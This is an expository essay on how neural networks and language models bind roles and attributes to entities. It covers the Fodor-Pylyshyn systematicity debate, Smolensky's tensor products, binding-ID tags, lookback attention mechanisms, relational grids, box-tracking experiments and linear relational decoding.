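Word position can serve as an index that distinguishes two biters, since they never occupy the same place in a sentence. When McCoy and colleagues tried to reproduce the vector for the full stop at the end of sentences with varied grammar, roles based on a word's distance from each end of the sentence worked much better than grammatical roles. These vectors seem to encode mainly word order. A network with only this information would still have to determine whether the second word names the biter or, in a passive sentence, the victim.

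### Fodor, Pylyshyn and Smolensky

Smolensky's method also responded to a broader attack on neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. For example, anyone who can think that the dog bit the man can also think that the man bit the dog. They held that neural networks, or "connectionist" models, gave no reason to expect this.

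They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and its rule is to write P whenever it has written something of the form "P and Q". The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works for "C and D" or for something much longer. The second machine is a network in which a node that stands for "A and B" activates a node that stands for "A". The "A and B" node has no part that means A. Its label looks complex, but changing the label wouldn't change what the network does. The link also doesn't work for "C and D", which needs its own nodes and link.

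By the same reasoning, somebody could build a network with a node for the dog biting the man but none for the man biting the dog. If people were networks like this, we would expect some of them to be able to think only one of the two thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading each node over many units makes no difference, because the individual units still don't stand for the dog or the man.

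They accept that a network could implement a machine of the first kind, which they call Classical. The network account would then describe the hardware, and the theory of thinking would still be the Classical one. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents this as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of thought, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they aren't an alternative to one.

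Smolensky's tensor products seem to escape the first half of the dilemma. The vector for *dog* is the same whether the dog bites or is bitten, and a system that can bind *dog* and *man* to either role can represent both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Smolensky also argued that this doesn't make the network merely a Classical machine, because the grid isn't a string of symbols and the network processes all of it at once.

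Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, raise two objections to Smolensky's approach. The first is that a network can hold the vector for a sentence about a dog without holding the vector for *dog* anywhere, whereas a tape that contains "A and B" also contains "A". They concluded that constituents that aren't actually present couldn't cause anything. The second is that showing how a network could be systematic doesn't explain why thinkers have to be. Hadley, a cognitive scientist at Simon Fraser University, traces this second objection to a general principle of nomological necessity, which says that systematicity should follow from the theory as a matter of law. He doubts that any other network at the time would have fared better than Smolensky's.

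The first objection now looks weak, because a constituent can evidently affect a model's behaviour without being a separate piece of the vector. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested this in GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI. They took the model's vectors for a sentence like "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted their estimate of *polite* bound to the object, and added their estimate of *polite* bound to the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit to fillers and roles, in tasks that included arithmetic and computer code, the intended change occurred 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

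The objection about necessity is harder to answer, but it applies to Classical machines too. A programmer could give the tape machine a rule for writing "the dog bit the man" and none for writing "the man bit the dog". Its symbols would have parts, but it would not be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine is systematic because they chose a rule that applies to any P and Q. So neither kind of machine has to be systematic, and we can only find out whether a particular machine is by examining it.

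The two sides never settled the matter. *On being systematically connectionist*, which appeared a few years after the first exchanges, found that no major defender of the Classical view had conceded in print. In 1997 Fodor was still replying to Smolensky, in an article subtitled "Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work".

McCoy and colleagues now defend limitivism, a position Smolensky proposed in 1988, which holds that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. They cite a result from the full stops, where a network rebuilt complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle layer. It got 71 per cent of them exactly right from the model's own vectors and 96 per cent from the formula's vectors, even though it had never trained on the formula's. They conclude that the model roughly implements a structure that the formula captures more cleanly. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that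 a rough symbol system is still a symbol system, and the experiments don't show which description is right.

### What attention can do

An ordinary layer multiplies activations by weights that stay fixed after training. Greff and colleagues attribute the binding problem to this, because it limits how far a network can reroute information to suit a particular input. Attention also multiplies activations by each other, which is close to what Smolensky's scheme requires.

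Consider a head at the full stop of "the dog bit the man". It scores each earlier token by how well a vector there, the key *kⱼ*, matches its own query vector *q*, and copies the token's value vector *vⱼ* accordingly. Leaving out the step that turns scores into proportions, the output is

Σ *vⱼ*(*kⱼ* · *q*) = (Σ *vⱼ* ⊗ *kⱼ*)*q*.

The right-hand side is unbinding. If the keys are roles and the values are their fillers, a query of (1, 0) retrieves the agent, which is the dog. In a real attention head, softmax would turn scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output would be mostly dog with some man. Scores of 10 and 0 would give almost pure dog.

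Attention can also store a binding. One head could copy the agent into one part of the full stop's vector, while a second head copies the patient into another part. "The dog bit the man" then gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and "the man bit the dog" gives (0, 1, 1, 0). These are the grids from the table, read column by column. The same two heads would work for other pairs, such as a cat and a vet.

All this assumes that the keys already encode which noun is the agent. The words "dog" and "man" don't contain that information, so earlier layers have to compute it from the word order, the verb and clues such as "by". They may never learn to do this, and a head that gives both nouns equal weight returns their average, (0.5, 0.5), for both sentences.

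Whether a network encodes the order of its inputs seems to depend more on its task than on whether it has attention. McCoy and colleagues trained small networks of several types, some with attention and some without, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. For every type, a formula with roles based on position reproduced the network's vectors well, and one with the same role for every letter did badly. When they trained the networks to sort the letters alphabetically instead, which made the original order irrelevant, the formula with the same role for every letter worked well.

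### Testing a role code on new fillers

Suppose a probe can distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It may have found a code for *agent* that works for any noun, or it may have found *dog-as-agent* and *man-as-patient*, which don't apply to cats and vets. We can't determine which by testing it on more sentences about the same dog and man, so we need to try other nouns. Dawlah and colleagues' probe failed on a new pair of nouns.

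We can find out whether a network reuses the same code for a role by fitting that code on some fillers and testing it on others. If *agent* has its own vector, or its own way of transforming a filler, what we learn from dogs and men should also work for cats. If the network instead has an unrelated feature for every combination, we can't use *dog-as-agent* to predict *cat-as-agent*.

McCoy and colleagues ran a version of this test that left out combinations rather than whole words. When they fitted their formula to a network's vectors for lists of letters, for example, they left out every list with C in third place. They could still fit a vector for C from lists with C in other places, and a vector for third place from lists with other letters there. They then checked whether the formula gave the right vectors for the lists they had left out.

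Elimination alone can produce a good score. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose that the formula has had no examples of A, C or D in these positions. It can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are six ways to fill the gaps, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With *n* new combinations of letter and position, the rate is 1/*n*!, so elimination always gives the right answer when only one combination is new. A test on "the dog bit the man" is therefore informative only if both the dog as biter and the man as victim are new to the formula, and even then guessing is right half the time.

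The formula did much better than this baseline when several combinations were new, except on the small transformers trained to interleave letters and on GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. It succeeded on the full stops of all seven language models and on GPT-OSS's other tasks, which included logic, code and changing the grammar of sentences. As a check, the researchers applied the method to networks they had designed themselves, and it generalised only when they had built in systematic binding. So these models seem to have role codes that apply across fillers, possibly alongside some joint features.

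But McCoy and colleagues withheld the combinations only from their formula. The language models may have been trained on all of them, so the result doesn't show how a model treats a combination that is new to it. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop systematic codes only for the combinations in its training data. Such a network would pass the new-filler test but lack the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

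## How language models tie an attribute to the right entity

Suppose a language model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", and someone asks it what Ann loves. The model can't have learned the answer in training, because this Ann exists only in the prompt. It has to work out that pie goes with Ann and keep that link in its activations. If it recorded only which words occurred, it would have to guess between jam and pie.

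Interpretability researchers have studied this kind of task a good deal, partly because the right answer is usually a single word and researchers can easily change which attribute goes with which entity.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding identifier. "Pete" and "jam" both get the first pair's tag, and "Ann" and "pie" get the second pair's. To answer the question, the model selects the food whose tag matches Ann's. The tags don't depend on the words, so "Tim loves tea" would get the first tag if it came first.

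They also proposed that the model attaches a tag by adding it. The activation for an attribute *a* in pair number *k* would then be

*f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *f*(*a*) stands for the word and *b*(*k*) for the tag. Entities such as Ann follow the same formula with their own *f* and *b*. For example, let *jam* be (2, 0, 0) and *pie* be (0, 2, 0), and let the two tags be (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The model then holds (2, 0, 1) at "jam" and (0, 2, −1) at "pie". If we subtract 2 from the last number at "jam" and add 2 to the last number at "pie", the foods stay the same but their tags change places. The model should now answer that Ann loves jam.

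Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. In one prompt, they state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in.

They first replaced the activations at one country with those from another prompt and kept the activations at all other words fixed. If the first country in the other prompt was Peru, the model should now put Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok. The models' answers changed in this way, so whatever ties the country to Alice must be in the activations at the country and at Alice's name.

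The next experiment tested whether the model relies only on word position. A transformer receives information about each token's position, and the researchers altered this information so that Alice and Bob seemed to have swapped places. The model's answers hardly changed. When the researchers did the same with the countries, the answers shifted slightly towards whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of who lived there.

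Finally, they exchanged the tags themselves. They averaged the difference between the second and first countries' activations over 500 samples, then added this average to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the people. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original text.

| What the researchers changed | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
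|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tags on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Tags on the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tags on both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries, using random vectors of the same size | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing because exchanging the tags a second time cancelled the first exchange. If the first exchange had merely damaged the activations, the second would have made things worse.

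The tags also work outside the task they come from. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from the prompts about capitals, each of which contained three pairs, and accuracy fell to about chance, or one in three. Adding tags estimated from other prompts about capitals raised it to 0.88. Tags from prompts about fruits raised it to 0.80, and tags from prompts about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71. Tags from short biographies, where the attributes are several tokens long, raised it to only 0.47. The researchers found tags in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, and exchanging tags worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used another method to bind attributes to entities.

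### Looking back through the list

In 2024 Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui found that the tags encode order, so the model in effect marks Pete and jam as "first" and Ann and pie as "second". This is compatible with the experiment on position, because the activations that Feng and Steinhardt moved already encoded the order.

Earlier that year, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the attention heads that pass along this kind of information. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the heads work on prompts about boxes. Suppose the model has to supply the next word after "the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the".

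1. In early layers, heads at the first mention of box number 1 gather information from the description, including where the peach comes in the list.
2. In middle layers, heads at the second mention of box number 1 look back to the first mention and copy this position.
3. Other heads then copy it from the box number to the last word of the prompt.
4. In later layers, heads at the last word use the position to find "peach" and raise its score as the next word.

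Prakash and colleagues later called this a lookback mechanism. Until the last step, the heads pass on the position rather than the word "peach". In the example of Pete and Ann, "Ann" in the question would lead back to "Ann" in the list, then to the position "second", and finally to "pie".

### Three routes to the answer

Finding an attribute by the position of its pair works well for two or three pairs but poorly for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found two further routes, lexical and reflexive. If the second pair in a list is Ann and pie, and the question is what goes with Ann, the positional route retrieves whatever is in the second pair. The lexical route retrieves whatever goes with the word "Ann". In the reflexive route, the model has already retrieved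 a pointer to "pie" and follows it to the word.

The model needs the reflexive route to answer a question like "Who loves pie?" A token can only draw on earlier tokens, and "pie" comes after "Ann", so the activations at "Ann" can't contain the information that she goes with pie. Searching for a name marked "goes with pie" would therefore fail. The model first has to get a pointer to "Ann" from the activations at "pie", and can then use it to find her name.

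In an ordinary prompt, all three routes lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | List | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | Tea |
| Alternative | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | Pie |

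They ran the model on the alternative prompt and copied the activation at its last token into the run on the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If that activation encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the original. If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it is a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the model doesn't use it, the answer should still be "tea".

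With 20 groups of words in the prompt, the positional route alone controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20 per cent of the answers from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Many other answers were words from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the route locates these middle groups only roughly. The other two routes compensate for this. The model relies mainly on the lexical route when the answer comes last in its group, as when someone asks what Ann loves, and on the reflexive route when the answer comes first, as when someone asks who loves pie. With only Pete and Ann, both pairs are at an end of the list, so the model probably relies mostly on position.

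The result for the reflexive route could also be explained if the researchers had copied the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, they copied the activation from an alternative prompt in which Ann loves cod, a word missing from the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod". When they copied the activation one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it answered "cod". So the activation at the earlier layer held something that works only if the word is in the prompt.

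Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three routes in a formula for the score of each possible answer *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*].

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to. *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, so words near *p* also get some of the score. The curve is wider when *p* is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive routes each favour a single word. The weights come from fitting the formula to the model's answers.

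The formula scored 0.95 for how closely it matched the Gemma model's predictions, where 1 means identical probabilities. A formula that always chose the word at position *p* scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every word the same probability. The researchers had made the routes disagree in these runs, so position may still be useful in ordinary prompts.

The balance also changes with the length of the text. When the researchers put filler sentences between the pairs, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens, the lexical route weakened and position became very imprecise for the first half of the list. They suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

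### A grid of entities and relations

So far each person has had only one attribute. If the text gives both where Jose was born and where he lives, "the second person" isn't enough to choose between the two cities. The model also needs to track the relation between Jose and each city.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that it uses two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. One of their examples says that Sean hails from Phoenix and resides in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city has its own cell in a grid:

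| | First relation: born in | Second relation: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| First entity: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second entity: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues tested two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on longer stories, each with three entities, four relations and twelve attributes. The stories covered five domains, such as the cities in people's lives and the countries where products are made or banned. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 stories for each domain from lists of facts.

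To find the indices, the researchers took the layer 15 activation at each attribute, such as "Berlin". They used partial least squares, a kind of regression that looks for a few directions in the activations that vary together with the labels, which here were the two indices, (2, 2) for Berlin. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly in both models. The researchers used random labels as a control. The signal was strongest between about layers 10 and 20. Plotted along the two best directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other.

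They then tested whether the models use this grid. After a story, they gave prompts of the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the right answer is Berlin. The prompt doesn't name the relation, so the model has to infer it from Sean and Perm. The researchers moved the activation at "Berlin" towards 10,000 points in the plane and recorded the model's score for "Berlin" at each. The score was highest in Berlin's own part of the grid and fell as they moved the activation away. For some domains, a few cells were missing or overlapped, which the researchers attribute partly to reducing the pattern to two dimensions.

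As a control, they disturbed the activations along either the directions they had found or random ones. In both models, accuracy fell sharply for the directions they had found and hardly at all for the random ones. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have done the same damage. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because most random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have little to do with the task.

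The steering experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the answer in a specific way. Given the prompt "like Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?", the model should answer with Jose's birthplace, Austin. Moving the activation at "Phoenix" from the first relation to the second should turn this into a question about where Jose lives. Such changes lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer expected after the change. Changing the entity index had the same kind of effect, as did changing either index at the last token. The model seems to take the relation from the example and the entity from the question, and to use both to find the right cell.

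### Whether the grid encodes order or meaning

The relation index could represent a relation's position in the story, such as "the second relation", or its meaning, such as "lives in". Dai and colleagues tested this with stories in which some relations had similar meanings. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In others, the first three or last three relations were similar. When they compared the activations along the directions they had found earlier, jobs with similar relations were close together, and the groups changed with the story as intended. The pattern was much less clear along random directions. The researchers conclude that the grid contains information about meaning.

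Order alone can't easily explain this, because the second and third jobs belong together in some stories and not in others. But the paper's examples also separate jobs that Bob simply has from jobs he dislikes, so the directions may reflect whether the text is positive or negative. That would be some information about meaning, but much less than a representation of each relation.

Another experiment counts against a simple code for position. The researchers kept the first entity's relations in their original order but shuffled those of the second and third, so a person's birth city might come third in the sentence about him. Directions fitted to the shuffled stories still predicted the indices well in the original stories, and vice versa, with an *R*² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The relation index therefore depends on the relation rather than its position in the sentence. The stories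 also vary the wording, as with "hails from" and "was born in", so the model has to treat different phrases as the same relation.

We can't tell from this whether the model stores "first relation" or "born in". In the stories about cities, the birthplace is always the first relation introduced, so both descriptions give the same label. Dai and colleagues could predict the labels almost as well after replacing 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 3, 9 and 27, and they infer that the activations preserve the order of the indices. A stricter test would introduce the same relations in a different order in each story.

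Comparing domains provides a little evidence about whether the index is only a number. If it were, directions fitted to stories about cities should also work for stories about countries. They worked much better for some pairs of domains than for others. Dai and colleagues improved the results by first adding a correction to the activations. But they calculated a separate correction for each cell, as the average difference between the two domains in that cell, so the correction can contain some information about the index being predicted. They acknowledge this possibility and found that the correction alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the original activations did.

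The results are also weaker for natural text. On a standard collection of documents with labelled relations, the researchers recovered the indices better when a passage closely resembled those used for fitting. They don't explain how the model assigns the indices, or what happens when something changes role, such as when a city that was someone's birthplace becomes the subject of the next sentence.

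### When the facts change

A fixed list of facts is easier to handle than a changing situation. Tang and colleagues studied prompts that describe seven boxes and their contents and then give instructions, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Put the watch into Box 1". The model then has to say what one box contains. A person might picture all seven boxes and update that picture after each instruction.

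The researchers looked for such a picture with linear probes on the last word of the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for which box each mentioned object was in had an accuracy below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 0.9, where chance was 0.5. The model had evidently collected the contents of that box at the last word, but not the contents of the others.

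The model could still have worked through the changes to that box one by one in successive layers. If so, probes should find the earlier contents in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence. Their probes also couldn't read a box's updated contents at the words of each instruction. They conclude that the model keeps the statements separate and combines the relevant ones when the question identifies the box. Their probes detect only linear codes, so the model could still be tracking the contents in a nonlinear form as it reads.

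The model handles putting an object into a box much as it handles the original description. It uses partly different attention heads, but they pass on positions in the same part of the activations. It handles removal with a different, crude method, marking the object as removed, which makes the model less likely to name that object as the contents of any box.

The researchers could read from the activations at the box number whether an object had been removed from that box. Erasing this information did not make the model name the object again, but erasing a mark at the object's own name often did. So the model had information about which object had left which box, but its answers depended on a mark that referred only to the object.

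This allowed Tang and colleagues to predict mistakes that the usual test would miss, because that test puts each object in only one place. They wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
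| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the instruction is to remove the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The instructions are to remove the peach from Box 1 and then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Cancelling the mark in a single layer corrected 59 to 74 per cent of the mistakes in the first two situations, and fewer in the third, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

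Removing is a relation between an object and a box. A model that is given "Remove the hat from Box 0" and then loses track of the hat in Box 3 has reduced this relation to a feature of the hat. The larger model made fewer of these mistakes, but it still made the first kind about half the time. Neither model is recent, and newer ones may do better.

### What leads a network to use tags

A network's training data matters because the network can sometimes get the right answer without binding anything. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to control the data. In one task, the network read a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so the network couldn't learn that any particular word went with any other.

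To check for tags, they averaged the activations at the last token over many sequences with a question about the first entity, and again over sequences with a question about the second. They then took a new sequence, subtracted one average and added the other. If the network used tags, it should now give the other entity's attribute. Both a transformer and a network without attention did so every time.

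Li and Webb used half of the entities to calculate the averages and the other half to test them. The same change therefore works for entities that weren't used in the calculation, as it should if the tag is independent of the word. But they don't say whether they also excluded these entities from training, so the test doesn't show that the network could bind a word that was absent from its training. McCoy and colleagues' experiments with left-out combinations have a similar limitation.

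The training data mattered more than the network's design. Changing the tag changed the answer in every case when any token could be either an entity or an attribute, but in only 44 per cent of cases when each token always had the same role. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the figure was 23 per cent.

In a simpler task, the network saw a pattern such as "cup hat cup" or "cup hat hat" and had to continue a new one, "pen bag", with "pen" or "bag". If some words appear only in the first role and the rest only in the second, the third word alone identifies the pattern. A network can then learn which words belong to which role and ignore the repetition. All the networks did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on. But when Li and Webb changed the activations to represent the other pattern, the answer changed 98 per cent of the time in networks trained on words that could fill either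 role, and almost never in those trained on words with fixed roles. When they reversed the roles of the words, networks that had trained on a small vocabulary with fixed roles failed. So a network can be almost always right on ordinary tests without having a general representation of the pattern.

These networks are very small and reproduced only some of the mechanisms found in large language models. Large models train on far more varied text, which makes shortcuts less useful overall. But words in ordinary text often keep to one role (for example, "Ann" rarely names a food), so a model may bind some kinds of words more reliably than others.

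### An address or a relation

The experiments show that language models can do more than record which features occur together. Swapping two tags changes the model's answer even though the words in the text stay the same. A model's activations can also link an attribute to the right entity when its answer follows a stereotype instead. Dai and colleagues tested an older model, Tulu-2-13B, on texts about people such as a nurse and a CEO, using a set-up from earlier work on propositional probes. When the text contradicted a gender stereotype, for example by making the CEO female, the entity index at the word "female" identified the right person 94 per cent of the time. The model's answers to direct questions were right only about 56 per cent of the time.

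It is less clear whether the model represents how the two things are related. On one reading, the tags only mark which things go together, so "Ann hates pie" would presumably give Ann and pie the same tags as "Ann loves pie". Feng and Steinhardt's finding that tags from coloured shapes can also link people to countries supports this reading, because being a colour and living in a country are different relations.

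Tags of this kind also don't show who did what to whom. In "the dog bit the man, the cat bit the vet", they would only pair the dog with the man and the cat with the vet. Feng and Steinhardt allow entities and attributes to have different tags, which could in principle mark their roles. But in their main experiments the entities are people and the attributes are countries, so the model can tell entities from attributes without using the tags.

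On the other reading, the address is one part of a larger representation. A database table also uses a row and column to locate "pie", and we still say that the table records what Ann loves, because the column has a heading and people use the table accordingly. The model's activations also contain the word "loves", and the tags only need to connect it with the right person and food. The grid fits this reading better than the simple tags do. Its relation index stays with "born in" when the order and wording change, and changing the index makes the model answer a different question.

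I think the first reading is right about Feng and Steinhardt's tags by themselves, but that the evidence on the grid doesn't yet decide between the two readings. In nearly all of these experiments, the model only has to find a word that is already in the prompt, and an address is enough for that, whether or not the model represents what the relation means. A better test would be to change the relation index and then ask the model about something that follows from the relation. If the change turned "Jose lives in Berlin" into "Jose was born in Berlin", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to Jose having been in Berlin as a baby and a lower probability to a letter sent there today reaching him.

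## How language models store a relation between two things

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" even though the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The model learned this fact in training, and its layers have to produce "Paris" from "France", or "euro" from "France" when the question is about money. It can't find the answer by a word's position or tag in a list, as it could in the experiments with Ann and her pie.

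### From subject to object

Researchers usually divide a fact like "France has Paris as its capital" into a subject (France), a relation (has as its capital) and an object (Paris). As a transformer processes the subject, its early and middle layers add information to the vector at the subject's last token. About halfway through the network, the vector for Miles Davis contains enough information to work out that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. Later layers select the fact needed to complete the sentence.

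Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula could replace this selection:

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

Here *s* is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and *o* is the last-layer vector the model uses to predict its next word. *W* is a grid of numbers and *b* is a list of numbers. Each relation has its own *W* and *b*, which stay the same for every subject. The *W* and *b* for a country's capital should therefore take France to Paris and Italy to Rome, while those for a musician's instrument should take Miles Davis to the trumpet.

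Hernandez and colleagues calculated *W* instead of training it. They used the model's derivative, which measures how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Suppose a network turned a single number *s* into *s*². At *s* = 3 the slope is 6, which gives the straight line 6*s* − 9. At *s* = 3.1 the line gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at *s* = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. Similarly, a formula based on a few subjects works for others only if the model's computation is nearly linear. The researchers averaged the derivative over eight subjects and then multiplied *W* by a constant, because the derivative underestimated how strongly the output responds.

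The researchers tested 47 relations with over 10,000 facts, mainly on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and kept only the facts the model got right. The relations covered famous people and places, the colours of fruits, the superlatives of adjectives, and the gender people associate with an occupation. For 48 per cent of the relations, the formula predicted the same next word as the model for most subjects.

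The formula failed for some relations that the model handled well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. The worst results were for relations whose objects are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly in one layer, so it may use a more complicated computation spread over several layers.

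A formula can predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them, so the researchers also tested whether they could use the formula's inverse to change the answers. To change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they subtracted the output vector for "trumpet" from the one for "guitar", multiplied the difference by an approximate inverse of *W*, and added the result to the vector for Miles Davis. If the formula is right, GPT-J should now answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. For several relations, such edits worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with that of someone or something for which the new answer is true, such as the guitarist Cat Stevens in this example. Editing also tended to work better for relations where the formula's predictions were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.84.

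The formula can also find a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote nearly 12,000 prompts that repeat a falsehood. One such prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then starts the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2 per cent of the time. When they applied the formula to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54 per cent of the time and in the top three 71 per cent.

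### Running the map backwards

"Paris is in France" relates two things, but it also gives Paris a property, that of being in France. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the same kind of linear map to find a direction for each such property. They start from the object, "France", and calculate

*v* = *W*†(*o* − *b*),

where *W*† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the 192 strongest of the roughly 4,000 directions in which *W* acts. They average *v* over several examples and scale it to length 1. The result, which they call a linear relational concept, should match the vector for "Paris" well and the vector for "Berlin" badly.

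Researchers can identify which country a city is in by comparing the city's vector with the direction for each country and picking the best match. In Chanin and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this method chose the right object 81 per cent of the time across the relations tested, compared with 73 per cent for a standard linear classifier. They also tried to change the model's answers by subtracting the direction for the original object and adding the one for a new object. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent when they used the classifier's directions.

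When Chanin and colleagues built the map from a single example, a city in China was a much better example than a city in France for finding the direction for "in France". Accuracy was 69 per cent when the example had a different object and 31 per cent when it had the same one. They can't explain this, but it at least shows that a map built from one object can work for another.

The test could not include relations such as "is the capital of", because each country has only one capital, leaving no second city to test. High scores can also come from guessing. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so a correct answer about a real Eastwood doesn't show that the model has stored that fact.

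A change in a model's answer also does not always mean that the underlying relation has changed. Dawlah and colleagues adapted this method to find directions for agent and patient in sentences such as one about a doctor treating a nurse. Moving the activations along these directions changed the models' answers about who did what, but affected the binding itself no more than control directions of the same strength did.

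### A relation or a property

A linear map that captures one relation shouldn't work equally well for a different one. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They fitted most of their maps by training on correct answers instead of using the derivative.

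Many of the maps were interchangeable. Three of them give the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. Each gave the expected answer about 65 per cent of the time for all three kinds of subject. Maps that output countries also worked on one another's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that such a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than encoding a particular relation. This would also explain why they could compress 47 maps, with 788 million numbers in total, into a network with fewer than a million numbers and still get better accuracy than with maps based on the derivative.

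But cities and landmarks can share a map to their countries without causing any mistakes, so it is more revealing to compare relations that have the same subjects and the same kind of object but different answers. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the capitals and largest cities of 22 countries where the two differ, such as Australia, whose capital is Canberra and whose largest city is Sydney. It also compares the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes.

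They split each map into a part that depends on the subject, *Ws*, and a constant, *b*. Then they combined the constant from one relation with the subject part from the other. The table shows how many of the resulting answers were right for the relation that supplied the constant.

| Relation that supplied the constant | With its own subject part | With the other relation's subject part | Constant alone |
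|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position played (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport played (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for capitals produced just as many capitals when it was added to the subject part, *Ws*, from the map for largest cities. So in these maps the constant seems to represent the relation, and *Ws* represents information about the particular country. For Australia, *Ws* might raise the scores of "Canberra", "Sydney" and "kangaroo", while the constant raises the scores of capital cities in general. "Canberra" would then score highest because both parts raise its score.

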